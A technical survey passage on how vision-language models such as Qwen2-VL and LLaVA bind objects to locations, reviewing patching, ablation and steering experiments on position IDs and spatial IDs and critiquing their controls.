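Each experiment needs two inputs. The clean input c₁ is the image and prompt above, and its correct answer a₁ is "purple". The modified input c₂ has the same prompt with a different image. The experimenter copies one head's output at a chosen token from a run on c₂ into a run on c₁. The patched run is c₁*, and a₁* is the answer that the three-stage account predicts for it. The score is

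s = (M(c₁*)[a₁*] − M(c₁*)[a₁]) − (M(c₁)[a₁*] − M(c₁)[a₁])

where M(c)[a] is the model's logit for answer a in run c. The first bracket is the predicted answer's lead over the original answer after patching. The second is its lead before patching, which is normally negative because the model gets the clean input right. The score is therefore the change in the lead.

Here is an example with invented logits, for a patch that should make the model answer "orange":

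| Run | "orange" | "purple" | Lead of "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.0 | 12.0 | −5.0 |
| Patched | 7.2 | 11.8 | −4.6 |

The score is −4.6 − (−5.0) = 0.4. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, the patch multiplied the odds of "orange" against "purple" by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The model would still answer "purple", which remains about 100 times as likely as "orange". The score would have to exceed 5 to change the answer. A positive score therefore shows that a head shifts the odds in the predicted direction, not that it controls the answer.

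Subtracting the clean lead also removes some side effects. For instance, the "a" at the end of the prompt lowers the logit of "orange", but this penalty cancels out if it is the same in both runs.

### Three conditions with the same two triangles

Assouel and colleagues designed one condition for each set of heads. The clean image always has orange on the left and purple on the right.

| Heads sought | Second image | Patched tokens | Predicted answer |
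|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | purple left, orange right | "orange triangle" | "orange" |
| ID selection | purple left, orange right | the final "a" | "orange" |
| Feature retrieval | orange left, pink right | the final "a" | "pink" |

In the retrieval condition, the orange triangle is on the right in the second image, so a retrieval head outputs "right" at the words that describe it. Patched into the clean run, this output gives the wrong location for the orange triangle. The selection heads receive "right" as the location already named and select "left". The feature retrieval heads then retrieve "orange" from the left side of the clean image, so the model should repeat "orange".

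The selection condition uses the same two images but keeps the prompt tokens unchanged. In the second image, the target is the purple triangle, now on the left, so a selection head outputs "left" at the final "a". The orange triangle is on the left in the clean run, so patching in this output should make the model repeat "orange" again.

The correct answer is "purple" for both images. A head that only carries the target's colour has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The predicted answer, "orange", is wrong for both images and can only come from combining a location from one image with the contents of the other.

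In the feature retrieval condition, the orange triangle stays on the left and the target stays on the right, but the target is now pink. Every position ID is the same in both runs, so patching a retrieval or selection head should have no effect. A feature retrieval head produces "pink" in the second run, so copying its result into the clean run should make the model output "pink", even though nothing in the clean image is pink.

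### Which heads score highly

Assouel and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families under these conditions, using scenes with two objects and averaging each score over 50 samples. In Qwen2-VL, the high-scoring heads appear in the order the account requires, with retrieval heads mainly in layers 12–16, selection heads in layers 18–19 and feature retrieval heads in layers 20–27.

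The exact boundaries are less certain. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues reported layers 15–17, 18–21 and 21–27 for essentially the same three conditions in the same model. The end of the retrieval range may also be poor evidence of where retrieval itself stops. A head at the prompt tokens can affect the answer only if its output reaches the last token through attention in a later layer. If that transfer is mostly over by layer 19, a head in layer 22 could hold the orange triangle's location and still score zero.

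The scores differ greatly in size between stages. The table gives the highest value marked on the colour scale of each published map of the heads, which approximates the strongest head's score.

| Model | ID retrieval | ID selection | Feature retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.16 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.14 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
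| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Patching the strongest feature retrieval head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B multiplies the odds of the predicted colour by about 33, compared with only 1.15 to 1.5 for the strongest retrieval heads. Scores rise from one stage to the next in every model except LLaVA-1.5-7B, where retrieval scores higher than selection.

The scores are more useful for comparing heads within a stage than for comparing stages, so they don't show that retrieval matters least. A feature retrieval patch puts the new colour directly into the vector that determines the next word, whereas the effect of a retrieval patch has to pass through two more stages, either of which can weaken it. Retrieval may also have more backups. If several heads record the orange triangle's location, replacing one leaves the correct location in the others.

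Attention patterns provide some independent support, because they match the connections that the three stages require. In four-object scenes, the five highest-scoring feature retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL attended, on average, mainly to the target's image tokens. The top selection heads attended mainly to the words describing the previous object in the prompt, and the top retrieval heads attended from an object's description to its image tokens.

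### The other object or this position?

The selection condition has the same ambiguity as the similarity results at the last token, because the named object's location determines the target's. A high-scoring head might output "choose left", or it might output "the object on the right is already named", which a later component uses to choose left. Either output leads to the orange triangle in the clean image, so both kinds of head score highly. The attention pattern doesn't distinguish them, because a head that only collects the locations of named objects would also attend to their descriptions.

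The condition does show that high-scoring heads carry some information about location. If a head's output contained only the rule "pick the object that the prompt hasn't named", patching it would leave the answer at "purple", because the purple object is the unnamed one in both images.

The conditions can show that position contributes to selection, but they cannot detect selection by content. Besides retrieval by position and by matching content, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a "reflexive" route in text-only language models, which uses a pointer from an item to itself. If a VLM's head held such a pointer to the purple object, the pointer would lead to purple in both images, and the head would score about zero.

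Adding objects helps distinguish "right is taken" from "choose left" only if the prompt leaves at least two objects unnamed. In that case, "right is taken" leaves more than one candidate, while "choose left" leaves only one.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, ran a better controlled test on Qwen3-VL-8B. Their images are strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" They paired inputs that differed in both image and question, so that each kind of content a patch could carry would produce a different letter:

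| What the patch carries | Letter in the patched run |
|---|---|
| nothing relevant | the run's own correct letter |
| the finished answer | the letter from the other run |
| the chosen location | whatever letter is at that location in the run's own image |
| the request, such as "heart" | the letter inside the heart in the run's own image |
| the layout of the other image | the letter, in the run's own image, at the place where the other image has its star |

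Patching the whole vector at the last token had almost no effect up to layer 20. In layers 23–29, it transferred the chosen location, and from layer 30 on it transferred the finished letter. Assouel and colleagues found the same order at the last token, but the alternatives are better separated here.

The choice of location started earlier, at the word "star". When Gandikota and colleagues patched 16 heads from layers 15–21 together at that word, the model gave the letter at the other run's location in 85.9% of cases. Patching 16 random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1%. These percentages measure the model's answers directly, so they are much stronger evidence than a score of 0.4. Gandikota and colleagues also patched the heads' queries and keys separately. Patching the queries transferred the request, and patching the keys of the image tokens transferred the layout, so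 the heads seem to work out the location by comparing the two.

A question about the star names its target, so the model doesn't have to choose among unnamed objects. To study that choice, Gandikota and colleagues used strips with the same shape in several panels and asked for the letter in each. They copied the vector at the comma after the first answer in one run to the last token of another run, in which the model hadn't written any letters yet. At layer 20, the patch made the model skip a matching panel in 91% of cases, as if it had already named that panel. In layers 22–28, the patch instead transferred the location of the panel that the model would have named next in the first run. In a more targeted version, patching at layers 20 and 21 made the model continue, about 98% of the time, with the first matching panel after the last one named.

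Qwen3-VL-8B therefore seems to track its progress and choose a position in separate layers, a few apart. If Qwen2-VL works similarly, some heads in layers 18–19 may record which objects are already listed, while others select the next one. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ. The model tracks its own answers when it lists letters, whereas the prompt supplies the list in the missing-object task.

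Haputhanthri and colleagues also found evidence of a record of counted objects in Molmo-7B, a VLM trained to write each object's coordinates as it counts. They replaced the model's attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another. When the other object came later in the usual sequence, the model continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When it came earlier, the model continued with objects it hadn't counted instead of starting again from that point. The choice of the next object thus depends on what the model has already counted as well as on where it last attended. A scene with two objects, one of them named, can't separate these two influences because only one object remains to be chosen.

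### Heads with more than one job

Each condition checks one prediction. A head that passes may also do other things, and it may pass for a reason other than the one its label suggests.

In Qwen2-VL, head 14 in layer 17 scored well in the retrieval condition, but in four-object scenes it attended mainly to the next object rather than the one the words described. When the prompt listed the objects out of order, it attended to the object that came next in raster order (left to right, then top to bottom). Head 22 in layer 19 also attended to the next object when the prompt listed them in the usual order. When the list was shuffled, it attended briefly to the object being described and then to the first object in raster order, which the prompt had not yet named.

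Assouel and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads work together to impose an order on the objects. The model does prefer raster order, which it used every time they asked it to list four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, though less consistently for irregular layouts. But these heads can also meet the retrieval condition without retrieving the named object's location. A head that selects the purple triangle's location early, at the word "orange", outputs "right" for the clean image and "left" for the swapped one. Patching "left" into the clean run favours "orange", just as it would if the head had retrieved the wrong location for the named object. The label "ID retrieval head" therefore covers every head that passes the test, including some that perform early selection.

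The boundary between selection and feature retrieval may not be sharp either. Both conditions patch the same token, so one head can score in both if its output contains a location and a colour. An independent replication with public code, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, found the same overall trend as the original in Qwen2-VL. It also found the three stages in Idefics2-8B, which the original patching experiments did not include. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision, however, the heads of the three stages were mixed across layers. The replication used one sample per condition instead of 50, so noise could explain much of this mixing. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the clean separation in Qwen2-VL is not universal.

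Evidence for an early stage also doesn't show how later stages work. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb trained small text-only transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. They patched between examples that ended in the same word but followed different rules, so the patch at that word could carry the rule but not a different word. Three heads in one layer passed this test, and they resembled heads that earlier work had found in large pretrained models. The pretrained models used further sets of heads to apply the rule and retrieve the answer, but the small ones rotated the vector at the last token so that the right word ended up in the part that determines the output. Li and Webb would have missed this difference if they had tested only the first step.

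### Removing heads while the model counts

Patching shows what changing a head's output can do. To test whether a model needs the heads, Assouel and colleagues removed them from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which did best on their counting task. The images contained three to eight objects, drawn from four colours and four shapes, in random cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The prompt asked for a numbered list of the objects, followed by the total in a fixed format.

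They ranked all 2,560 heads by each head's highest score across the three conditions, then set the outputs of the top or bottom heads to zero. Accuracy fell to 0% without the top 250 heads but was still close to 70% without the bottom 500.

The contrast shows that the scores predict which heads matter for a task other than the one that produced them. It is weaker evidence that the heads matter because they handle position IDs. If the six possible totals were equally common, a model that always gave the same number would be right about one time in six. An accuracy of 0% therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. This could be caused by a failure of selection, for example if the model kept listing the same object and never reached a total, or by general damage to its ability to write text. Reading the lists would help to distinguish these two causes.

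The bottom heads are also a weak control. A head may rank low because it does little in any task, or because patching has no effect in its layer. The top heads are probably concentrated in the middle and later layers. If they were all in 15 layers, for example, ablating them would remove more than 40% of the heads in those layers. A fairer control would be to ablate 250 random heads, with as many in each layer as there are top heads, and to repeat this many times.

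Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how much such controls can matter. They selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly the heads attended to relevant parts of an image. When they blocked the heads' attention to the image, two of the sets reduced performance far more than any of 250 random sets matched by layer. But when they used the heads to steer the model towards part of an image, none of the 12 sets did better than its random controls. Individual random sets ranged from steering the model strongly in the right direction to steering it in the wrong one, so one comparison set, matched or not, is too few. The negative steering result doesn't carry over directly to position-ID heads, because Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by attention patterns rather than causal scores. They also checked that blocking attention to the image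 did little harm on questions the model could answer from text alone. An equivalent check here would be to have the model count items in a written list.

*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* did not replicate the counting result. Accuracy was similar whether the top heads or the bottom heads were removed. The rankings again came from one sample per condition, and if those rankings were mostly noise, the two groups would contain much the same mix of heads. The original result may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

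### Sorting heads by objects, attributes and relations

The three conditions distinguish heads by their step in a single task, whereas Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, sorted them by question type. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on 12,647 questions about photographs, most of them yes/no questions such as "Is the object red?"

Wang and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the relevant part of a photograph and an image editor to change just that part, for example from red to green. They kept the cases in which the edit made a correct answer wrong, then restored activations from the original image one layer at a time. Information about objects had its main effect in about layers 5–10, and information about attributes and relations in about layers 9–15.

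They found the individual heads differently, by masking. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Heads are "positive" if masking them lowers this probability the most on questions the model gets right, and "negative" if masking them raises it the most on questions the model gets wrong. The positive heads differed between objects, attributes and relations, while many of the negative ones were the same for all three.

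| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attributes | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 93.4% | 83.3% |
| 10 positive heads removed | 75.0% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| 10 random heads removed | 77.5% | 93.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 negative heads removed | 81.8% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Positive heads amplified, negative heads weakened | 82.8% | 95.0% | 90.7% |

Removing the positive heads lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, so LLaVA relies on them only modestly. The largest drop was almost 11 points, for InstructBLIP on relations. The gains from removing negative heads are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads and measured accuracy on the same questions. But the gains aren't just a product of that choice, since accuracy still improved when they chose heads using only a tenth of the questions, and when they removed the same heads on other datasets,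 including one with open-ended questions.

In Wang and colleagues' list for LLaVA, head 11 in layer 0 helps with questions about objects but hurts on questions about relations, even though they describe positive and negative heads as mutually exclusive. This is another reason not to assign each head a single role.

V-SEAM also can't show where its heads fit in the three-stage account. To answer whether a car is red, a model has to find the car and then read its colour, and masking a head that does either could lower accuracy. The missing-object conditions separate those two steps. However, they score only the first word of the answer, so they show which heads fetch a colour but not whether the same heads fetch a shape. At the matching step, at least, one set of heads can serve both features. Gandikota and colleagues found that the 16 heads at the word "star" also computed the location when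 the question identified a panel by colour.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) similarly finds largely distinct attention heads for locating an object and for judging its spatial relations. It patches heads from a run on an image containing the object into a run on the same image with the object removed. But this removes the object's location, colour and shape together, so a head that restores the answer could have carried information about any of them. Swapping two triangles changes only their locations, which makes it easier to tell what a patched head contributed.

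## Editing position codes to change which object is described

Editing a position code is more selective than patching an attention head's output, which transfers everything in that output from one run to the other. The experimenter estimates the vector that represents a location and adds it to the model's activations, leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then describes a different object, changing the location was enough to cause the switch. Assouel and colleagues edited position IDs in attention heads and image tokens, and Kang and colleagues edited spatial IDs in the words that name objects.

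### Estimating a position ID and exchanging it

Let oₕ(x) be the output of head h for input x. Assouel and colleagues collect a set of inputs Xᵢ in which the relevant object has position ID i, for example 0 for the left and 1 for the right, and average the head's output over them:

dᵢ = E[oₕ(x)] over all x in Xᵢ

If the same kinds of object appear equally often on both sides, their colours and shapes contribute equally to d₀ and d₁. The difference d₀ − d₁ then contains little except the difference between the two locations. To exchange the original ID for a target ID, they compute

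õₕ(x) = oₕ(x) + α(d_target − d_original)

where α sets the strength of the edit. They do this in the K heads that scored highest in the patching experiments.

Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs in text in the same way, and both methods assume that the location code is a vector added to the rest of the output. If so, α = 1 exactly replaces the old ID with the new one. With α = 10, the edited output contains ten times the new ID minus nine times the old one, which no real image would produce. A large α can still be necessary, because the heads outside the top K still supply the old ID and the edit has to outweigh them. Success with α near 1 is therefore better evidence of how the model normally works than success with a large α.

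### Two coloured animals

Assouel and colleagues first tried the exchange on 200 rendered images with realistic lighting, shadows and occlusion. Each shows two animals of different colours on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. Each animal is a camel, dolphin or elephant, and is green, red or white. Their positions vary a little, but one is always clearly on the left.

Suppose a red dolphin is on the left and the prompt is "There is a red dolphin and a". The target is the animal on the right, so the selection heads should output ID 1. If ID 0 replaces it, the model should name the red dolphin again. Assouel and colleagues edited the outputs of the retrieval and selection heads. They edited the queries of the feature retrieval heads, since these heads are supposed to use the ID to look up the correct image tokens. In all seven models, edits to each of the three sets of heads produced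 the predicted colour more than 79% of the time.

That figure comes from the best settings Assouel and colleagues found. They tried about a dozen values of K, from 2 up to 100 or 200, with a wide range of strengths for each. Choosing settings this way inflates the result somewhat, but it's unlikely to explain success in all 21 combinations of model and head set.

A more serious difficulty is that the predicted answer, "red", is already in the prompt. An edit that disabled the selection heads might also make the model repeat the last colour in the prompt. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often this happens. Without that comparison, the animal test shows that these heads can control which animal the model names, but is weaker evidence that the edit works by changing a location.

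### Editing the keys of the image tokens

If the feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, the keys of that object's image tokens must contain something that matches the ID. Assouel and colleagues tested this in six of the models by asking for the colour of a named shape and exchanging the codes of two objects, o₀ and o₁:

K̃(o₀) = K(o₀) + α(d₁ − d₀)

K̃(o₁) = K(o₁) + α(d₀ − d₁)

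Here dᵢ is the average key, in the same layer, over the tokens of objects at position i. The values still encode the original colours. A model that uses the triangle's location to find its colour should now attend to the other object and report that object's colour.

The researchers fixed α at 2 and edited the layers that contain the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads. They made the edit before the language model applied RoPE, so the code they changed was part of the tokens' contents and not a product of the rotation. The exchange was highly effective in all six models.

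Assouel and colleagues gave more detail about Qwen2-VL in the 2025 version of the paper. The images had four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, each with its own colour and shape, and the edit swapped two objects' position codes without applying a multiplier. When the edit was made in layers 21–28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. This is the most convincing editing result. An edit that only confused the model would produce each of the image's three wrong colours about equally often, so it would match the prediction about a third of the time. The predicted colour also isn't in the prompt, so the model couldn't have copied it from there.

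The same edit had much less effect before layer 21, as the account predicts. It also had much less effect when applied to all layers at once, which is odd because these include the layers where it works. Perhaps changing the earlier keys disrupts the step in which the model finds the triangle, so that it has no clear location to look up later. Editing the values of the image tokens in layers 5–15 did change the model's answers. This fits the retrieval stage, where heads copy an object's location from the image into the prompt tokens.

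Assouel and colleagues conclude that position IDs are stored locally, in the tokens that cover each object. The edits show that changing those tokens is enough to redirect the model, but they don't rule out that the background carries the code too. Cui and colleagues' swaps in Qwen2-VL worked reliably only when they included the background around the squares. The results may differ because the key edit applies again in every chosen layer, while a swap happens only once. After a swap, the squares' tokens could recover their old location in later layers from background tokens earlier in the sequence.

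### Reusing IDs for questions about spatial relations

A general-purpose location code should work in more than one task. To test this, Assouel and colleagues estimated IDs from the missing-object task and added them while the model answered questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" a reference object. They used the 100 highest-scoring selection heads, with α = 2:

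õₕ(x) = oₕ(x) + αdᵢ

Here i is the location of the correct answer, and they subtracted nothing. Accuracy rose significantly in five models. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-32B already answered almost every question correctly, so they had little room to improve.

The improvement is evidence that the later heads can use a position ID from another task, because a code specific to the missing-object prompt would not have helped. It isn't evidence that position IDs help a model reason about relations. The experimenter has already worked out which object is left of the triangle and supplied its location, so the model only has to retrieve the colour at that location and doesn't need to understand "left of". A stricter test would supply the location of a wrong object and check whether the model reports that object's colour.

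### Repeating the first object in a photograph

Photographs present a further problem, because nobody knows in advance which ID a model assigns to which object. Assouel and colleagues assumed that the IDs follow the order in which the model lists things. They used photographs from COCO, divided into a source set and a target set:

1. Give the model a source image with the prompt "In this image there is 1. a", and record the first two objects that it lists.
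2. Take the output of the selection heads at the end of that prompt, where the model is about to name its first object, and average it over the source images.
3. For a target image in which the model lists, for example, a cat and then a mug, use the prompt "In this image there is 1. a cat 2. a".
4. Replace the output of the selection heads at the last token with the average from step 2.

The model should now output "cat" again instead of "mug". Assouel and colleagues tested five LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL models using the top 50, 100 and 200 heads, and take the results as evidence that the models also use position IDs when processing real photographs.

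The average in step 2 may not represent a position. The first object that a model lists can be anywhere in a photograph, so averaging over many photographs should blur any specific location, unless the model usually begins in the same area. In all the source runs, the model hasn't listed anything yet, so the average could instead mean "start of the list", which would also make the model begin again with the cat. Gandikota and colleagues found this kind of record of progress in Qwen3-VL-8B, separate from the choice of a location. The COCO test supports the claim that these heads influence which object comes next in real images, but it doesn't show that they do so through a spatial code.

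### Relative or absolute position

"Left" can mean the left side of the picture or the left side of a group of objects. To separate the two meanings, Assouel and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid and filled only a 2 × 2 square of cells with objects. The square could be in any corner of the grid. The centre cell belongs to all four possible squares but has a different position in each. For example, it is the lower right cell of the top left square and the lower left cell of the top right square.

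With an absolute code, the object in the centre cell should have the same ID in every arrangement. With a relative code, that object's ID should change with the arrangement, and the lower right objects of all four squares should share an ID.

In a representational similarity analysis of the last token's activations, the relative prediction fitted clearly better than the alternative in Qwen2-VL and all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The result was similar in Idefics2-8B, but the difference was less pronounced in the LLaVA-1.5 models. The comparison is fair because the two predictions overlap little. Their tables of distances correlate at only about 0.37 if all 16 combinations of square and cell are equally common. A principal component plot for Qwen2-VL also supports the relative prediction, since the vectors for the centre object cluster by arrangement.

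#### Patching between two arrangements

Similarity is only correlational evidence, so the selection heads were also patched. For example, the first image might have its objects in the top left square, with a prompt that names three of them and leaves out the one in the centre cell. The second image might have its objects in the bottom right square, with a prompt that names two of them and leaves out the ones in the centre cell and the lower right cell of that square. The experimenter copies the selection heads' output at the last token from the first run into the second.

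| Code in the patched output | Object the model should name in the second image |
|---|---|
| absolute ("centre of the picture") | the one in the centre cell |
| relative ("lower right of the group") | the one in the lower right cell of the square |

The results agreed with the similarity analysis. The Qwen models favoured the object in the same relative position, and the LLaVA result was again weaker. This test improves on the animal test because neither predicted answer is in the prompt, so a model can't produce either one by copying.

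Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may differ because of its position embeddings or its much smaller training set. Both are plausible, but two LLaVA-1.5 models are not enough to choose between them. The safest reading is that LLaVA uses a mixture of the two codes, or a relative code that these methods detect less clearly.

Cui and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. They found that the position code a language model builds for itself is mostly relative, while the vision encoder supplies both relative and absolute codes. The encoder's position vectors describe where a patch is in the picture, so a relative code can't come directly from them. The model has to compare objects with one another to produce one.

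#### A place or a number in a list

Even in the Qwen models, "relative position" could mean two things. The ID might be a rough coordinate, such as "lower right", or a number in reading order, such as "fourth". A 2 × 2 square can't separate the two, because the lower right object is always fourth. Irregular layouts could help, since the lower right of three objects in an L shape might be third.

A code that numbered objects in reading order would be more like the binding IDs of text-only models, and would fit Qwen2-VL's tendency to list objects in raster order.

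The patching test also doesn't show whether the heads output the chosen position or a record of the positions already named, because its first prompt names every object but one.

### Spatial IDs in the words for objects

Questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" name both objects. Mirror swapping had shown that the middle-layer activations of the two object words encode location. Kang and colleagues then isolated this location information as a vector called the spatial ID.

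Let φ(o; i, j) be the activation of the word for object o, at a chosen layer, when the object is in column i and row j of an m × m grid. Averaging over all the cells gives the part that doesn't depend on location:

φ̄(o) = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ φ(o; i, j)

Subtracting it leaves the spatial ID for that object, and averaging over N objects gives a universal one:

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o)]

For a dog in the top left cell, the subtraction removes what is common to the word "dog" across all the images, and averaging over objects removes anything specific to dogs in that corner.

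Kang and colleagues placed two rendered 3D objects on a 4 × 4 grid over a natural photograph in each image. They combined 90 pairs of objects with four sizes and every possible pair of cells to make 86,400 images, although a much smaller set gave similar vectors. In the middle layers, the IDs formed an approximate 4 × 4 grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. The word "left" fell nearer the leftmost IDs and "right" nearer the rightmost. The wording of the question made little difference. Even when the prompt only asked whether the objects were in the image, the model's representations of the object words still contained the objects' locations, so the model seems to record location whether or not the question requires it.

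#### What the grid shows about the code

Either absolute coordinates or a relative code could produce the regular grid. Suppose the word for an object encoded only whether the other object was to its right or left. When the first object is in the leftmost column, 12 of the 15 cells open to the other object are to its right and none are to its left. In the next three columns, the right and left counts are 8 and 4, 4 and 8, and 0 and 12. The differences are 12, 4, −4 and −12, which are evenly spaced, so a left-or-right marker averaged over all the images would give four evenly spaced columns.

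Other results suggest that the code contains more than such a marker. Kang and colleagues used the IDs to change answers about whether two objects were near or far apart, and whether one object was between two others. But the grid alone can't show whether spatial IDs are relative or absolute, so it doesn't conflict with what Assouel and colleagues found in the Qwen models.

### Steering answers with spatial IDs

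To steer an answer, Kang and colleagues added one ID to the activation x of an object's word and subtracted its mirror image, the ID on the opposite side of the grid:

x̃ = x + Δ(i, j) − Δ(m − 1 − i, j)

The experiment used 100 COCO photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another. Adding the rightmost ID made the answer "right" more likely, and adding the leftmost ID made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, as in mirror swapping.

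A larger test used the IDs most likely to reverse each answer in 11 models. An answer counted as swapped if the correct word and its opposite changed places in the model's ranking. The median swap rate was about 64% (the paper gives both 64.4% and 64.6%), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own activation, a factor they chose after trying several. Subtracting the opposite ID should make the edit even longer, because IDs from opposite sides of the grid point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, although Kang and colleagues argue that it brings the length back down. If the IDs form a square grid, the total edit for an object at the edge is about seven to nine times the length of the original activation. With edits this large, the random vectors are an essential control, and they show that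 disturbance alone can't account for the result.

A model that lost all information about location and guessed would swap about half of its answers. The median of 64% is therefore only 14 points above guessing, though it is well above the effect of noise. Kang and colleagues chose the three layers where the spatial IDs worked best and reported the effect of noise at those same layers, which slightly favours the IDs.

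The average hides large differences between models. Kang and colleagues compared IDs from the object words with IDs from the words for directions in the question, and added each kind to both kinds of word. The numbers are success rates in per cent:

| Model | From object words, added to object words | From object words, added to direction words | From direction words, added to object words | From direction words, added to direction words |
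|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA, 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

In every model, the object words were the best source of IDs and the best place to add them. This is good evidence that location information is concentrated in these words, even in LLaVA, where fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Some location information is evidently elsewhere in the prompt, since adding the IDs to "left" and "right" had a considerable effect in the Qwen models.

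#### Height and depth in LLaVA

A two-dimensional grid has no axis for depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an object's ID up or down changed answers about "in front" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below". Moving it horizontally did not affect answers about "above" and "below", so LLaVA separates vertical position from horizontal position but not from depth.

The paper is inconsistent about which depth word goes with "above". In the steering results, the IDs that favour "above" also favour "front". In the comparison of word vectors, the main text pairs "above" with "behind", while the figure caption pairs it with "front". Pairing "above" with "behind" would make more sense if the model learned the association from photographs, because things further away on the ground usually appear higher in the picture. Either way, LLaVA seems to rely partly on height to answer questions about depth. In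 some of the other models, the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated, which might lead those models to confuse left and right with up and down.

### When there are only two possible answers

Many of these tests offer only two answers, so any disturbance that changes the answer produces the predicted one. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, measured how much this matters. They renumbered the columns of patches in the image encoder, so that column w of W became column W − 1 − w. Each patch kept its pixels but got the position code of the mirrored location.

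On 383 left-or-right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored picture 84–93% of the time. This result alone suggests almost complete control. Further tests rearranged the columns in other ways, using questions where both objects could be located and the models had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored picture. The ranges below also include Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

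| Change to the column numbers | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Rearranged, objects still in their original order | 19–50% |
| Rearranged, objects in reverse order | 60–74% |
| Mirrored | 84–96% |

When the objects stayed in order, the correct answer according to the new column numbers stayed the same, yet up to half of the answers flipped. Both the order of the objects and the damage from scrambling the columns therefore affect the answers. Kang and colleagues' noise result, 29.5%, falls within the range found when the columns were scrambled but the objects stayed in order.

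More answer options make the two effects easier to separate. In Qwen3-VL-4B, with four options (left, right, on and under), 91% of the answers that changed after mirroring still switched to the opposite relation, compared with 3–12% after random rearrangements of the columns. This is another reason to give more weight to the key edits in scenes with four objects than to the animal test.

### Two codes or one process

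| | Position IDs | Spatial IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers find them | keys of image tokens, and outputs of heads at the prompt tokens and the last token | activations of the words that name objects |
| What the task asks for | the colour or shape of an object | a relation between two named objects |
| What the location is for | finding the image tokens to read | comparing one location with another |
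| Relative or absolute | relative in Qwen, less clear in LLaVA | undecided |

The two accounts overlap most clearly at the prompt's words. The location information that retrieval heads write at "orange triangle" fits the description of a spatial ID, and the word "dog" could get its location the same way.

After that, a left-or-right question only requires comparing two locations, while the missing-object task requires a new location and a colour from the image tokens. A single process could do both, with a shared first stage and different later stages.

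The location codes probably have a common origin too. Kang and colleagues found that a linear map from just three dimensions of the models' position encodings accounts for at least 85% of the variation in the spatial IDs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mirroring experiment adds causal evidence. Renumbering the encoder's columns changed most left-or-right answers, while mirroring the language model's own position numbers for image tokens changed at most 2.8% of them. Mirroring the language model's numbers is a weak test in the Qwen2.5-VL models, because those numbers hardly affect attention between tokens of the same image, but the result was similar in InternVL3, where they have a larger effect.

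An experiment on colour partly reconciles the two accounts. Kang and colleagues paired images that differed only in which of two objects had which colour, and swapped activations between them while the model answered a question about colour. In their main example, swapping the activations at the word "backpack" had no effect, as expected if they hold only the backpack's location, which was the same in both images. Swapping those at the colour words changed the answer in the middle layers, and the same held on average over 100 images. They infer that the activations at each colour word contain that colour's location, and that the model picks the colour whose location matches the backpack's.

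This would be binding by location, even though the question doesn't mention location. However, the swap would have the same effect if the word "red" had picked up "backpack" rather than a location from the image tokens, which would be matching by content. Spatial IDs could help distinguish these two explanations. If the model matches locations, adding the other object's spatial ID to the word "backpack" should make it report the other object's colour. If spatial IDs and retrieved position IDs are the same code, adding the same vector to "orange triangle" in the missing-object task should make the model repeat "orange".

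## Redirecting attention to a chosen part of the image

Editing a position code changes an attention head's attention weights only indirectly, through its queries and keys. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, changed the attention weights directly. They looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention follows the image region the model is currently describing. They call these gaze heads, and they tested what happens when they force these heads to attend to a different region.

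### Finding gaze heads with comic strips

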